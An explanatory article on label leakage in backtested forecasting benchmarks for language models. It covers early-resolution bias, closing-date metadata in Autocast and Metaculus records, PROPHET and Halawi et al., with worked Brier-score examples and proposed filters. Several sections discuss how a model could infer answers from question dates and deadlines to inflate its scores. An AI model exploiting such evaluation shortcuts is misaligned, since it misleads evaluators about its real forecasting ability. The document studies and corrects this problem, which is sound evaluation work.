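# Label leakage through question metadata and timing in backtested forecasting benchmarks

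## How a backtest works and what counts as leakage

In a backtest, a forecaster predicts events as of a past date, and the tester already knows the outcomes. Traders have tested strategies on old prices this way for decades. Researchers now use backtests to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimate the probability of public events such as election results, share price changes and product recalls.

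The questions usually come from public forecasting platforms. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities and the site combines them. Polymarket and Manifold are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price works as a probability. Polymarket uses real money, and Manifold mostly uses play money.

A backtest is useful only if the answer stays hidden from the forecaster. In machine learning, a test item's label is its correct answer. Label leakage occurs when the forecaster receives information about the outcome that would not have been available, or would not have meant the same thing, on the past date in question. It is the forecasting version of a general machine learning problem, which *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines as the use of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

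### Why researchers test on past events

The cleanest way to judge a forecaster is a live test, in which evaluators collect predictions on open questions, wait for the events, and then score the predictions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, but note that it can take months or years. The main bot tournament in Metaculus' *FutureEval*, in which developers enter forecasting programs, runs on a four-month cycle. Its spring 2026 questions resolved between January and May, and Wilson (2026) published the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September.

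Live tests also tend to be small. That spring round scored 297 questions, and the professional forecasters who served as the human benchmark answered only 99 of them. In the next round, the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). Scores vary so much between questions that a lead this small is almost no evidence of who forecasts better.

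Nobody can rerun a live test, either. Live benchmarks "run on wall-clock time" (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast-Dojo*), so a model released next year cannot be tested on last spring's questions as they stood then. Waiting for questions to resolve also makes it impractical to train a model on the results, since training needs a great many scored forecasts.

In principle, backtests avoid all of these problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual reasoning. Developers announce a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. A tester can therefore pick events that happened after the cutoff but before today. The model cannot have read about them, and the outcomes are already known, so its forecasts can be scored. The tester hopes to recover the probability that the model would have given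 at the time. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) say in *Hindcast* that only this forecast was ever useful, because it is the one a trader or an analyst could have acted on.

### The dates on which everything turns

In an invented example, a flood has closed the Harrow Bridge, and a platform posts the question "Will the Harrow Bridge reopen to traffic by 31 December 2025?" Six dates matter for a backtest built on this question.

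| Date | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2025 | Opening | The platform publishes the question and people begin to forecast. |
| 28 February 2025 | Knowledge cutoff | The model's training data ends, according to its developer. |
| 1 March 2025 | As-of date | The model has to forecast as if today were 1 March. Nothing later should reach it. |
| 14 May 2025 | Resolution date | The bridge reopens and the question resolves Yes. |
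| 1 September 2025 | Collection date | The makers of a benchmark download all questions that have an outcome. |
| 31 December 2025 | Deadline | By this day, according to the schedule set at opening, the question has to settle. |

The question resolved seven and a half months before its deadline, which would have been unlikely if the answer were No. The bridge could reopen on any day of the year, but a No could not be confirmed until the end of 31 December unless the city demolished the bridge first. If the bridge had stayed shut, the question would still have been open on 1 September, and the benchmark's makers would have left it out. This selection produces early-resolution bias, which Lehmann (2025) describes in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*.

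Platforms use different names for these dates. Metaculus asks a question's author for a "resolution date", meaning the date when the resolution is expected, which the table above calls the deadline. It also asks for a closing date, after which nobody can forecast. The two dates can differ. In a Metaculus record about a recall of liquid egg products, reproduced in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), forecasting closed on 18 September 2024, and the scheduled and actual resolution dates were both 13 days later, on 1 October.

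A question's metadata is everything attached to it besides the event it asks about, including its dates, status, source, answer options, crowd forecast and later edits. Manifold's documentation for programmers includes a sample record for the question "Will I write a new blog post today?" The record holds a creation time, a closing time, a probability of about 0.90, a trading volume, the answer (Yes) and the time of resolution. Anyone who builds a backtest from such records has to decide which fields the forecaster may see. Removing the answer still leaves many values that were set or updated after the question opened.

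### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability of Yes, and y is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the score for one question is

(p − y)²

and the score for a test is the average over its questions. Lower is better. The Harrow Bridge reopened, so y = 1:

- a forecast of 0.5 scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25
- a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
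- a forecast of 1.0 scores (1.0 − 1)² = 0

If the bridge had stayed shut, the same three forecasts would have scored 0.25, 0.64 and 1. Someone who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.8. That expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.2 for a forecast of 1.0. A forecaster who has seen the answer can forecast 0 or 1 without risking a bad score.

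Even a faint hint can improve a Brier score substantially. Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information would give 0.5 to an event that happened, and a leaked cue moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.75. The score falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. That drop is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general property of the Brier score when leaked information moves a forecast part of the way to the outcome.

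A Brier score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the base rate, the share of comparable questions that resolve Yes. A forecaster who always answers with the base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the questions resolve Yes and lower when the outcomes are lopsided, as they often are. *Hindcast* started from 3,427 resolved Polymarket markets, of which 2,851 (83%) resolved No. On that pool, a program that answered 0.17 to every question without reading any of them would score about 0.14, which looks like skill when compared with the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

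The other baseline is the crowd forecast, which is the market price or the human forecasters' combined probability on the as-of date. On Metaculus it is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A later crowd forecast can't be used. By 13 May the price on the Harrow Bridge question would have reflected the road crews packing up, so comparing a forecast made on 1 March with that price would be unfair, and showing the price to the model would be even worse.

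Scores on questions with more than two possible answers do not belong in the same ranking as scores on yes-or-no questions. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where most of the evaluation events have several options, the market's prices score 0.498. On yes-or-no questions, that score would be far worse than the score from answering 0.5 every time.

### The test for leakage

A cue counts as leakage unless it would have been available to someone forecasting live at the as-of date and would have had the same predictive value then. Three cues for the Harrow Bridge show why both conditions are needed.

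Suppose that 12 of the last 40 bridges closed by floods reopened within a year. A live forecaster could have looked that up on 1 March 2025, and it would have been as good a guide then as it is in a backtest. If a model answers 0.3 using this base rate, its answer reflects no specific information about this bridge, but using the rate is not leakage. A rate counted from the benchmark's own answer key would be leakage, because most of those outcomes did not exist yet on 1 March.

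A closing date recorded after the question resolved is leakage. On 1 March, the question's page listed 31 December as the closing date. In a record downloaded on 1 September, the same field may contain 14 May. According to Manifold's documentation, a market's closing time is the earlier of the date its creator chose and the time it resolved. In one sample record there, the closing and resolution times match to the millisecond. A reader who sees "by 31 December" in the question and 14 May in the closing field can conclude, without knowing anything about bridges, that the bridge almost certainly reopened.

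Scheduled dates are the natural replacement for actual ones. *forecasting*, collingray's public dataset of Metaculus and Manifold questions, gives only the scheduled closing date, even for markets that closed early, so that the date is safe to show to a model. Metaculus has made the distinction visible in its data. In *Updates to Metaculus API*, christian announced that the fields "close_time" and "resolve_time" would become "scheduled_close_time" and "scheduled_resolve_time". On Manifold, a date that looks like the original schedule may be a later edit, because creators can change the closing date while a market is open and can reopen a closed market, according to the site's help page.

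The hardest of the three to spot is a question that exists only because the event made the news. Suppose a language model writes a benchmark's questions from newspaper articles, phrasing them as if they had been asked beforehand. One of these back-generated questions reads: "Will a lorry carrying honey overturn on the Harrow Bridge in the first week of June 2025?" Nothing in it dates from after 1 March, so in principle anyone could have written it that day, but nobody would have. A live forecaster who was asked it would rightly give a probability close to zero. In the backtest, the sensible answer is close to one, because the most likely reason for such an odd question is an article reporting the accident. Paleka and colleagues make the general point that the news favours things that happen and rarely reports that something didn't happen when everyone expected it not to. The cue passes the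 first half of the test because the words were available on 1 March, but it fails the second because they would not have implied then that the event had happened.

An ordinary deadline can leak the answer in the same way. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and says that the answer can already be graded. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that the search would find nothing in the next five years. The deadline gives the answer away only because the question can be graded before the deadline passes. The same is true of the Harrow Bridge question, whose deadline of 31 December points to Yes because the question appears in a collection of settled questions gathered on 1 September.

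A forecaster can make this deduction only if it knows or guesses that the question comes from a backtest and roughly when the makers collected it. A model trained on questions from the same collection would not need to guess, because it could learn the pattern from the examples. It is harder to establish whether models do exploit such shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues admit that they have no proof that published scores would drop if someone removed the shortcuts, but they argue that the scores are hard to trust because the systems could have used the shortcuts.

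### Four channels

Information from after the as-of date can reach a forecaster through four channels:

- **Selection and timing of questions:** which questions enter the test, and the dates attached to them, can depend on how the events turned out.
- **Wording:** a question written or edited after the event can carry traces of the outcome in its phrasing or its level of detail.
- **Retrieved documents:** a model that searches for evidence can find pages that someone wrote or updated after the as-of date.
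- **Memory:** the model's training data can include reports of the outcome.

Knowledge cutoffs are supposed to prevent leakage through a model's memory. Zhang and Stadie give the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the training data runs past the announcement, the model may recall the answer. Recent training data can also give a model an advantage that isn't leakage. If a model has a cutoff of 28 February 2025, its training data may include news of a repair contract for the Harrow Bridge signed that month, which an older model's data would lack. Anyone forecasting on 1 March could have read the same news, so the newer model's advantage is fair. Zhang and Stadie call this advantage recency and distinguish it from both skill and leakage.

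Official cutoffs are also imprecise. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this is not conclusive, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

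Telling a model to ignore what it has learned from after the as-of date does not prevent leakage (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge would have been valid at a given date.

A tester can address leakage from documents by freezing an archive at the as-of date, and leakage from the model's memory by choosing a model whose training ended early enough. Neither measure stops the questions from leaking information, because their selection, dates and wording reach the forecaster through the prompt.

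## Metaculus and the questions that resolved before their deadline

Anyone who sees the Harrow Bridge question in a benchmark collected before its deadline can infer its answer. Many Metaculus questions have far more distant deadlines. Under its rules, Metaculus resolves a question before the deadline if events have met the question's criteria or if it is clear that they no longer can.

### Why only one answer comes early

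Many long-range questions take the form "Will X happen by deadline D?" Suppose a benchmark's makers collect resolved questions on a date C, before D.

1. If X happens before C, the platform resolves the question Yes and the makers collect it.
2. If X has not happened by C, it still could, so the question stays open and the makers pass over it.
3. The platform can resolve the question No only when D arrives, and by then the benchmark is finished.

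Every question of this form with a deadline after C enters the benchmark with the answer Yes, except in the occasional cases where something permanently rules X out.

Early resolution is harmless when the deadline has also passed by the collection date. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang et al., 2024) includes a sample question from Metaculus: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" SpaceX's rocket lifted off on 20 April, so the question resolved ten days early. The paper's data runs into 2024. If the rocket had not lifted off, the question would have resolved No at the start of May and could still have been collected, so its presence in the dataset gives no clue to the answer.

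Some questions can only fail early. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester who asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" The Queen died in September 2022, which settled the question as No. A Yes would have had to wait for her hundredth birthday in April 2026. A forecaster who meets this question in a backtest from 2025 can rule out Yes without knowing anything about her health. The same goes for questions about whether a ceasefire will hold or a minister will stay in office until some date. In each case a change can settle the question on any day, while the status quo has to last until the deadline. (By the end of 2026 the question about the Queen had become safe to use, because by then either answer would have been known.)

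If a dataset contains both kinds of question, the surplus of Yes answers and the surplus of No answers may roughly cancel. The overall share of Yes answers would then look normal, but a forecaster could still work out each answer from the question's wording.

Questions about scheduled events mostly avoid the problem. Lehmann gives the example "Who will win the 2023 Super Bowl?" Nobody can resolve this question before the game, whichever team wins, so neither answer enters a dataset sooner than the other.

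### What it does to a score

Take 1,000 questions that all ask whether some event will happen within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance of happening in that time, with the same risk every year. The chance of getting through all ten years without the event is 0.8, so the chance of getting through one year is the tenth root of 0.8, or about 0.978. That makes the yearly risk about 2.2%. After t years, the expected share of questions that have resolved Yes is

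1 − 0.8^(t/10)

The table compares two forecasters on the questions that have resolved so far. The perfect forecaster always predicts the true probability, 20%. The other is a model that treats every resolved question as a Yes and so always predicts 100%.

| Years since opening | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Brier score, perfect forecaster | Brier score, "it resolved, so Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
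| 2 | 44 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 106 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 9 | 182 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

For nine years, the perfect forecaster scores very badly and the model scores almost perfectly. Then 800 questions resolve No at once. The perfect forecaster's final score is 0.16, the best anyone could expect without further information about the events, and the model's is 0.80.

A real benchmark would mix such questions with ordinary ones. Suppose the makers collect after two years and add 956 questions whose deadlines have passed, on which both forecasters honestly score 0.20. The averages over all 1,000 questions are then:

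- perfect forecaster: (44 × 0.64 + 956 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.219
- model: (44 × 0 + 956 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.191

The model's 0.028 lead over its rival comes entirely from 44 of the 1,000 questions (4.4%).

The bias distorts more than the comparison between forecasters. It also makes honest probabilities look too low. Let p be the chance that an event happens by its deadline, and q the smaller chance that it happens by the collection date. Let s be the share of questions whose deadlines have passed by then. If the questions are otherwise alike, the share of Yes answers among those collected is

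(s × p + (1 − s) × q) / (s + (1 − s) × q)

If every deadline has passed, s is 1 and the formula gives p, the correct value. If none has, s is 0 and the formula gives 1. For any s in between, the result is above p. For the 20% questions, with half the deadlines past and the other half eight years off, the result is about 23%. Checked against this dataset, the perfect forecaster's 20% forecasts would look too low. A model trained on the dataset would learn the same error and carry it into live forecasting, where questions that are still pending also count.

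### Lehmann's simulation and the Metaculus data

Lehmann, an economist at the Technical University Bergakademie Freiberg, calls this "surprisingly-early bias" and first tested it on 100,000 simulated events. Each event had its own probability distribution over time and a random deadline, and a perfect forecaster gave the exact probability that it would happen by that deadline. Lehmann then collected the settled cases at ten evenly spaced moments and checked the forecaster's calibration, meaning whether, for example, events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. At each of the first nine moments, events happened more often than the forecaster had predicted. The predictions matched the outcomes only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed. Since the forecaster was perfect, the apparent error can only have come from the way the sample was drawn.

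The real data came from Metaculus. In August 2024 Lehmann collected every resolved yes-or-no question, which gave 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had deadlines after the collection date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in August 2021. Another was whether the United States would again list the gray wolf as threatened or endangered before 2030.

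Lehmann compared calibration with and without those 35 events. Including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts, a statistically significant shift (p < 0.01). The frequency could only rise, because Lehmann counts only events that happened before their deadlines. The shift is large given that these events account for only one question in 58, but it is small compared with the errors that forecasters make on individual questions. It would be larger in a dataset with more distant deadlines.

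Lehmann notes that Metaculus already adjusts for this bias in its public track record, the page where it reports how accurate its forecasts have been. Researchers who use the raw questions have to make the correction themselves, as Lehmann did.

Lehmann also warns of a second problem with events that can happen before the deadline. Forecasters who gave such an event a high probability may get a good score soon, while those who gave it a low one have to wait for the deadline, so impatient forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the probability. Unlike early-resolution bias, which arises only when somebody assembles the data and can be removed with a filter, this problem changes the forecasts themselves, so no later choice of questions can easily undo it.

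### Forecasts of AI milestones

Metaculus also asks when something will happen, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. In an older set of 41 such questions about artificial intelligence, seven had resolved when an analyst checked, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. In five cases, forecasters had given the event less than a 25% chance of happening so soon.

Because most of the questions had distant deadlines, the first few to resolve were bound to be the ones where things moved quickly. That record alone therefore suggests that AI was advancing faster than forecast. It is fairer to compare the outcomes of all 41 questions, including the unresolved ones, with how likely forecasters had thought each was to resolve by then.

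| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

Using the lowest probability in each band, forecasters expected at least 5.75 of the eleven questions in the top three rows to have resolved (5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25), and four had. If anything, AI was moving a little more slowly than they had predicted. This is weak evidence about forecasters, because the sample is tiny and commenters thought that one of the unresolved questions in the top row should already have counted as resolved. But it illustrates the bias well, because adding back the unresolved questions was enough to reverse the conclusion.

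Lehmann points out that the bias can make good forecasts look bad and can also partly conceal bad ones. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of Metaculus and of PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, found that forecasters on both tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. If the data included many questions that resolved early, the Yes answers they added made the measured overestimate smaller than the true one.

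### Early-resolved questions in two benchmarks

Halawi and colleagues built one of the best-known language-model forecasting systems. It searched for news, passed summaries to versions of GPT-4, and combined several forecasts into one. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms. The questions all opened after 1 June 2023 and resolved by January 2024.

Those two conditions let in questions that resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. If the share is the same in the test set, that is about 35 questions. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Halawi and colleagues print a sample question with the same pattern, which asks whether Donald Trump will issue another collection of NFTs (digital collectibles) before the 2024 presidential election. It opened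 in November 2023 and resolved Yes that December, almost eleven months before the election. If Trump had issued nothing, the question would still have been open when Halawi and colleagues gathered their data.

They knew that early resolution points to Yes. They explain this in their evaluation section, and they chose forecast dates that would not depend on when a question resolved. They did not apply the same reasoning when choosing questions.

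The share was higher in *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs forecasting questions with news articles that a model can search. Paleka and colleagues examined an early version, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, and found that at least 10% of them were trivial for anyone who knew that cutoff. Tao and colleagues have since replaced the questions with a main set of 612 and a second set of 43, all from Polymarket. They still select questions by resolution date, taking those that resolved in January 2025. A question asking whether something would happen by June 2025 could therefore be included only if it resolved months early, which usually means the answer was Yes. The 10% figure comes from the old questions and may not hold for the new ones.

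PROPHET has another selection step that depends on the outcome. For each article, Tao and colleagues have a language model estimate how much the reported event raised the probability of the answer that turned out to be correct. A question goes into the main part only if at least one article scores above 0.7. This is meant to keep questions that the news gave a forecaster some chance of getting right. But a live forecaster can't choose questions this way, since the calculation needs the answer, and questions with unexpected outcomes are the most likely to be excluded. The effect is probably modest, because only 43 of the 655 questions went into the second part.

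Tao and colleagues argue that little leakage remains, because models did much better with the ten highest-scoring articles than with none. That comparison can't rule out leakage through the choice of questions, since a deadline that reveals the answer would do so with or without the articles.

### How much the shortcut could have been worth

The audit shows that a shortcut existed but not whether any model used it. The count still allows a rough estimate of how much the shortcut could have affected scores.

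Suppose a model would honestly have scored 0.25 on each of the early-resolved questions in Halawi and colleagues' test, and that it used the shortcut to score 0. Its average would fall by

0.038 × 0.25 = 0.0095

The system's reported score was 0.179, trailing the human crowd's 0.149 by 0.030. If it had used the shortcut on every one of those questions, its score without the shortcut would have been about 0.189, widening the gap by a third to about 0.040. That would still have been well ahead of the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. The human forecasters could not use the shortcut because they made their predictions live, when nobody could know which questions would resolve by January 2024.

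An effect of 0.0095 matters more for the smaller differences in the same work. Halawi and colleagues attribute an improvement of 0.007 to fine-tuning, the extra training they gave one of their models. They also report that the system beat the crowd, scoring 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247, when it forecast only if the crowd was unsure, the question was in the earlier part of its life, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. If early-resolved questions were as common in that subset as in the whole test, the shortcut could account for the entire lead.

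The shortcut's effect could be larger than this estimate, because 3.8% is a minimum and 0.25 is a generous score for an honest forecast of an unlikely event that happened. A forecaster who reasonably gave such events a 20% chance would score 0.64 on them. The shortcut would then improve the average score by about 0.024, which is most of the reported gap.

There are reasons to doubt that the system got close to the full benefit. When the models were tested without news search, their prompts gave the question, its background and its opening and closing dates, but not the collection date, so a model would have had to guess it. The full system was also underconfident on the questions used to tune it. Events it gave a probability near 1 happened even more often than it predicted, whereas a forecaster that had worked out the answers would have given those events higher probabilities.

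The model could also have learned this shortcut in training. Halawi and colleagues trained on questions that had resolved before June 2023, so any "Will X happen by D?" question with a later deadline was almost certain to be a Yes. They kept only model answers that had scored better than the crowd. On questions that resolved Yes, those answers gave higher probabilities than the crowd did, so they could have taught the model to raise its forecast whenever the deadline was far away. But they discarded answers more than 0.15 away from the crowd's probability and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast before training on them, so any bias towards Yes was probably small.

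The same arithmetic gives a larger figure for PROPHET. If the scores on 10% of the questions went from 0.25 to 0, the average would fall by 0.025. Searching the articles step by step improved GPT-4.1's score on the newer questions by 0.032 with the better of two search tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.022. The other four models gained less than 0.01 or got worse. A benchmark with 10% of its answers exposed could not reliably measure differences of that size.

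Rankings may be more reliable than scores. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a flaw that helps every system equally doesn't change their order. But some systems can exploit a shortcut more than others, and a more capable model may be more likely to notice one.

### Keeping only the questions that could have gone either way

The fix is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the collection date. Paleka and colleagues recommend this rule, and Lehmann's filter, which keeps only questions scheduled to resolve before the data was collected, is nearly equivalent. A benchmark collected on 1 September 2025 has to leave out the Harrow Bridge question, even though its answer is known. One collected in mid-January 2026 can include it, because by then a closed bridge would have led to a No.

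The filter has to compare each question's deadline with the collection date and ignore the date on which the question resolved. An easy mistake is to remove every question that resolved before its deadline. In the example with 1,000 questions, all 200 Yes answers arrive early and all 800 No answers arrive on time. A tester who removed the early ones ten years later would have only No answers left, and a model could score perfectly by forecasting 0 every time.

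The tester also needs the right deadline. Metaculus lists a resolution date for each question but warns that this date is often approximate. The site requires authors to state the relevant date or period in the question's text, so the text is a more reliable source for the deadline.

Delays in resolving questions can bring the bias back. A No may take days or weeks to appear on the platform after the deadline, while most of the Yes answers from the same batch are already there. Sometimes the delay is much longer. One person who had written many AI questions on Metaculus promised to resolve up to 40 that were overdue, and 18 months later had not done so. Leaving some time between the last deadline and the collection date helps, as does looking up the outcomes of overdue questions instead of dropping them.

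The main drawback of the repair is that it removes long-range questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* shows how few there were to begin with. In March 2023 the paper covered 5,335 questions, of which 2,337 had resolved. The average time from publication to resolution, counting the expected dates of open questions, was 27.6 years, though some very distant dates raise this average. Forecasts made five years ahead could be scored on only eight questions.

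Language models face a tighter limit because the deadlines must fall between the model's knowledge cutoff and the collection date. With a cutoff of 28 February 2025 and collection on 1 September, no forecast can cover more than about six months. Paleka and colleagues note that this window is shrinking because developers now train on data from closer to the release date and replace models sooner. They also warn that a model that does well over short periods may not do well over long ones. Removing early-resolved questions makes the lack of a long-range test more obvious, but it doesn't make the problem worse, because those questions never tested long-range forecasting fairly.

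### Forecasts spread over time

Where possible, Lehmann would rather ask forecasters how the probability is spread over time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in parts of California over the following 30 years. It gave one area a less than 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck there, with magnitudes up to 7.1. Scoring the forecasts only on the earthquakes that have happened so far would make the Survey look too optimistic, but the areas that have stayed quiet can't be scored until 2038. If the Survey had given a probability for each year, researchers could compare the forecasts with the record at any time.

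Where forecasters gave only a single probability for the whole period, a tester can estimate the probability for a shorter one by assuming the risk is the same every year. Under that assumption, a 10% chance over 30 years is a chance of about 4% over the first 11.

The method fixes the test in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over ten years means a chance of about 4.4% over two. The tester can now score every question on whether the event happened within two years, which gives 44 Yes answers and 956 No answers. The perfect forecaster scores 0.042. The model that always says Yes scores 0.956, because the pending questions are back in the test.

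The assumption of constant risk can be badly wrong. If a treaty expires in year nine, most of the risk of its collapse may fall near the end, and a forecaster who knew that would look too pessimistic after two years. With a language model, the tester can avoid the assumption by asking for the probability that the event will happen by each of several dates. Comparison with people is harder, because on ordinary yes-or-no questions the crowd gave one probability for one deadline, and nobody can recover how it would have spread that probability over time. The makers of a benchmark also have to save the questions that are still open on the collection date, because this method requires them and a download of resolved questions leaves them out.

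## Autocast and the closing date supplied with each question

The as-of date can leak a question's answer even if the question could have gone either way by the collection date. Suppose a tester collects the Harrow Bridge question in January 2026, after its deadline, and asks a model for a forecast as of the day before the question closed. The question closed when the bridge reopened on 14 May, so the as-of date is 13 May. If the bridge had stayed shut, the as-of date would have been 30 December. A model that sees the 13 May date and the 31 December deadline, and knows how the tester picks dates, can tell that the bridge reopened.

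This problem came up publicly in 2022 with Autocast, an early benchmark that tested language models on questions from forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. They added more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date, so that a model could read only what had appeared before its forecast. The models of the time did poorly, with the best answering 65.4% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.4% for the human crowd.

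A public competition followed, with $625,000 in prizes according to the ML Safety Newsletter. The Autocast competition page lists 14 September 2022 as the opening date of the warm-up round.

### What came with each question

An Autocast record contains the question, its background, the possible answers, its publication and closing times, whether it has resolved, the answer if there is one, and a dated series of crowd forecasts. It also contains the number of forecasts and the links participants posted in the comments. Several of these values build up over a question's life, so a copy saved at the end contains more than a forecaster could have seen at the start.

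Zou and colleagues put questions that had closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 in the training set and later ones in the test set. They also allowed training on unresolved questions, using the crowd forecast in place of the missing answer. However, they warned against training on crowd forecasts made after that date.

Entrants could see the publication and closing times of the test questions. In *Usage of data before May 2021 for questions of 2019, 2020*, a post on the competition's forum, pjmathematician (2022) asked how the limit on training data applied to test questions from 2019 and 2020. Another entrant replied that only the closing time mattered, and that the test questions closed between mid-2021 and mid-2022. The organisers confirmed this.

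Zou and colleagues also balanced the true-or-false questions. They used a version of GPT-3 to write the negation of each one, checked the result by hand, and added it with the opposite answer. Half of the answers are Yes, so a model can't gain accuracy from the fact that most events don't happen. But balancing doesn't remove clues given by the dates. If an early close shows that the Harrow Bridge reopened, it also shows that the answer to the negated question, "Will the Harrow Bridge stay closed until 31 December?", is No.

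### Planned or actual closing time

The closing date leaks the answer only if it is the date the question actually closed, not the planned one. Zou and colleagues do not state which they supply, though they mention that a question can resolve before its "planned closing date". Metaculus' older data interface had a separate field, "effected_close_time", which christian lists among the fields the site later removed. Both dates may therefore have been available.

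Most of the evidence suggests that the closing date is when a question actually ended, rather than when it was planned to end. Autocast's questions cover periods from days to decades, and some of those with distant deadlines would have resolved early. If the dataset listed planned dates, these questions would have closing times years ahead, but every closing time in the test set fell before mid-2022. Zou and colleagues also say in one place that the crowd series runs to the closing date and in another that it runs until the question resolves. Both descriptions fit if the closing date is the actual end.

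The closing-date field may be inconsistent, though. hrosspet (2022, *Questions without time-zones*) found 172 questions whose publication times had a time zone but whose closing times did not, which suggests that the closing times came from more than one source. Some questions, such as the one on egg recalls, also stop accepting forecasts before the deadline by design, and that kind of early close does not leak any information about the outcome.

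Deleting the closing time would not have hidden when a question ended. When nlothian (2022), in *"weeks below" questions that do not include dates*, asked how to handle flu questions that didn't name the weeks they covered, the organisers suggested treating the last date in the crowd series as the resolution or closing date. Zou and colleagues withheld articles published after a question closed or resolved, so the newest article a model can find also shows roughly when the question ended.

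If a question asks when something will happen, its actual closing time can reveal almost the whole answer. One of Autocast's questions was "When will the US-Canada border reopen?", and the answer was 8 November 2021. If the platform closed the question because the border had reopened, a model could copy the answer from the closing-date field.

### The objection on the forum

Eight days after the warm-up round opened, the organisers replied to an entrant's criticisms in a forum thread called *Forecasting*. The competition scored only the final forecast for each question, and the entrant argued that many questions became a "historical fact lookup" if the event had still not happened one or two days before the end. The entrant added that a model could score very well by leaning towards Yes whenever the closing date fell long before the date named in the question, and proposed scoring forecasts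 on a random sample of dates instead.

The organisers agreed that the time left before the closing date was a useful clue for some true-or-false questions and thought good models should use it. But they doubted it was enough for a high score, because some questions resolve unexpectedly and others stay uncertain until they close. They gave the example of a question about a merger involving Israel's Labor party before the 2022 election. They said the time left was not informative in itself for other types of question, although a model that read the latest news carefully could still get very close to the answer. They called random dates a good suggestion that would make the competition much harder and said they might try something similar in a later round, but they kept the final forecast for the current one.

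The lookup problem makes a test easy, but it isn't leakage, because someone forecasting live on 30 December would also know that the Harrow Bridge was still shut with one day left to reopen. Leaning towards Yes on 13 May does rely on leakage, because a live forecaster on that day would not know that the question was about to close.

One of the organisers' examples of an unexpected resolution, a Metaculus question asking when Elizabeth II would cease to be Queen, undermines their argument. The timing of her death was hard to foresee, but a backtest that places the forecaster just before the question's actual close reveals the date.

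Their doubt about high scores has some support. Halawi and colleagues report that no machine-learning system came close to the human forecasters on Autocast, despite the large prizes. But the human score was hard to match, because Zou and colleagues used the crowd's last forecast before closing, and the crowd grew more accurate while a question was open. The systems were also weak by current standards. The largest that Zou and colleagues tested had 4.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so a poor result from such a system is little evidence that a modern model would miss the clue.

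### What two dates are worth

Take 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen by D?" whose deadlines have all passed. Suppose that 300 resolve Yes, and that 240 of those (80%) do so more than a week before the deadline. The tester asks for a forecast as of the day before each question closed. A simple rule can forecast from the as-of date and the deadline without reading anything else:

- If the deadline is more than a week away, the question must be one of the 240 early ones. The rule says 100% and scores 0.
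- Otherwise the question is one of the remaining 760, of which 60 resolve Yes. The rule says 60/760, or 7.9%.

Its Brier score over all 1,000 questions is

0.76 × 0.079 × 0.921 = 0.055

Always forecasting the base rate of 30% would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A live forecaster could legitimately achieve some of this improvement. Suppose, for simplicity, that all questions have the same scheduled length and that the 240 early answers all arrive halfway through. A live forecaster should then forecast 30% in the first half of a question's scheduled period and 7.9% after that. Those forecasts score 0.173 on this test. The remaining 0.118 of the improvement comes from knowing that the tester's date is the day before the question ends.

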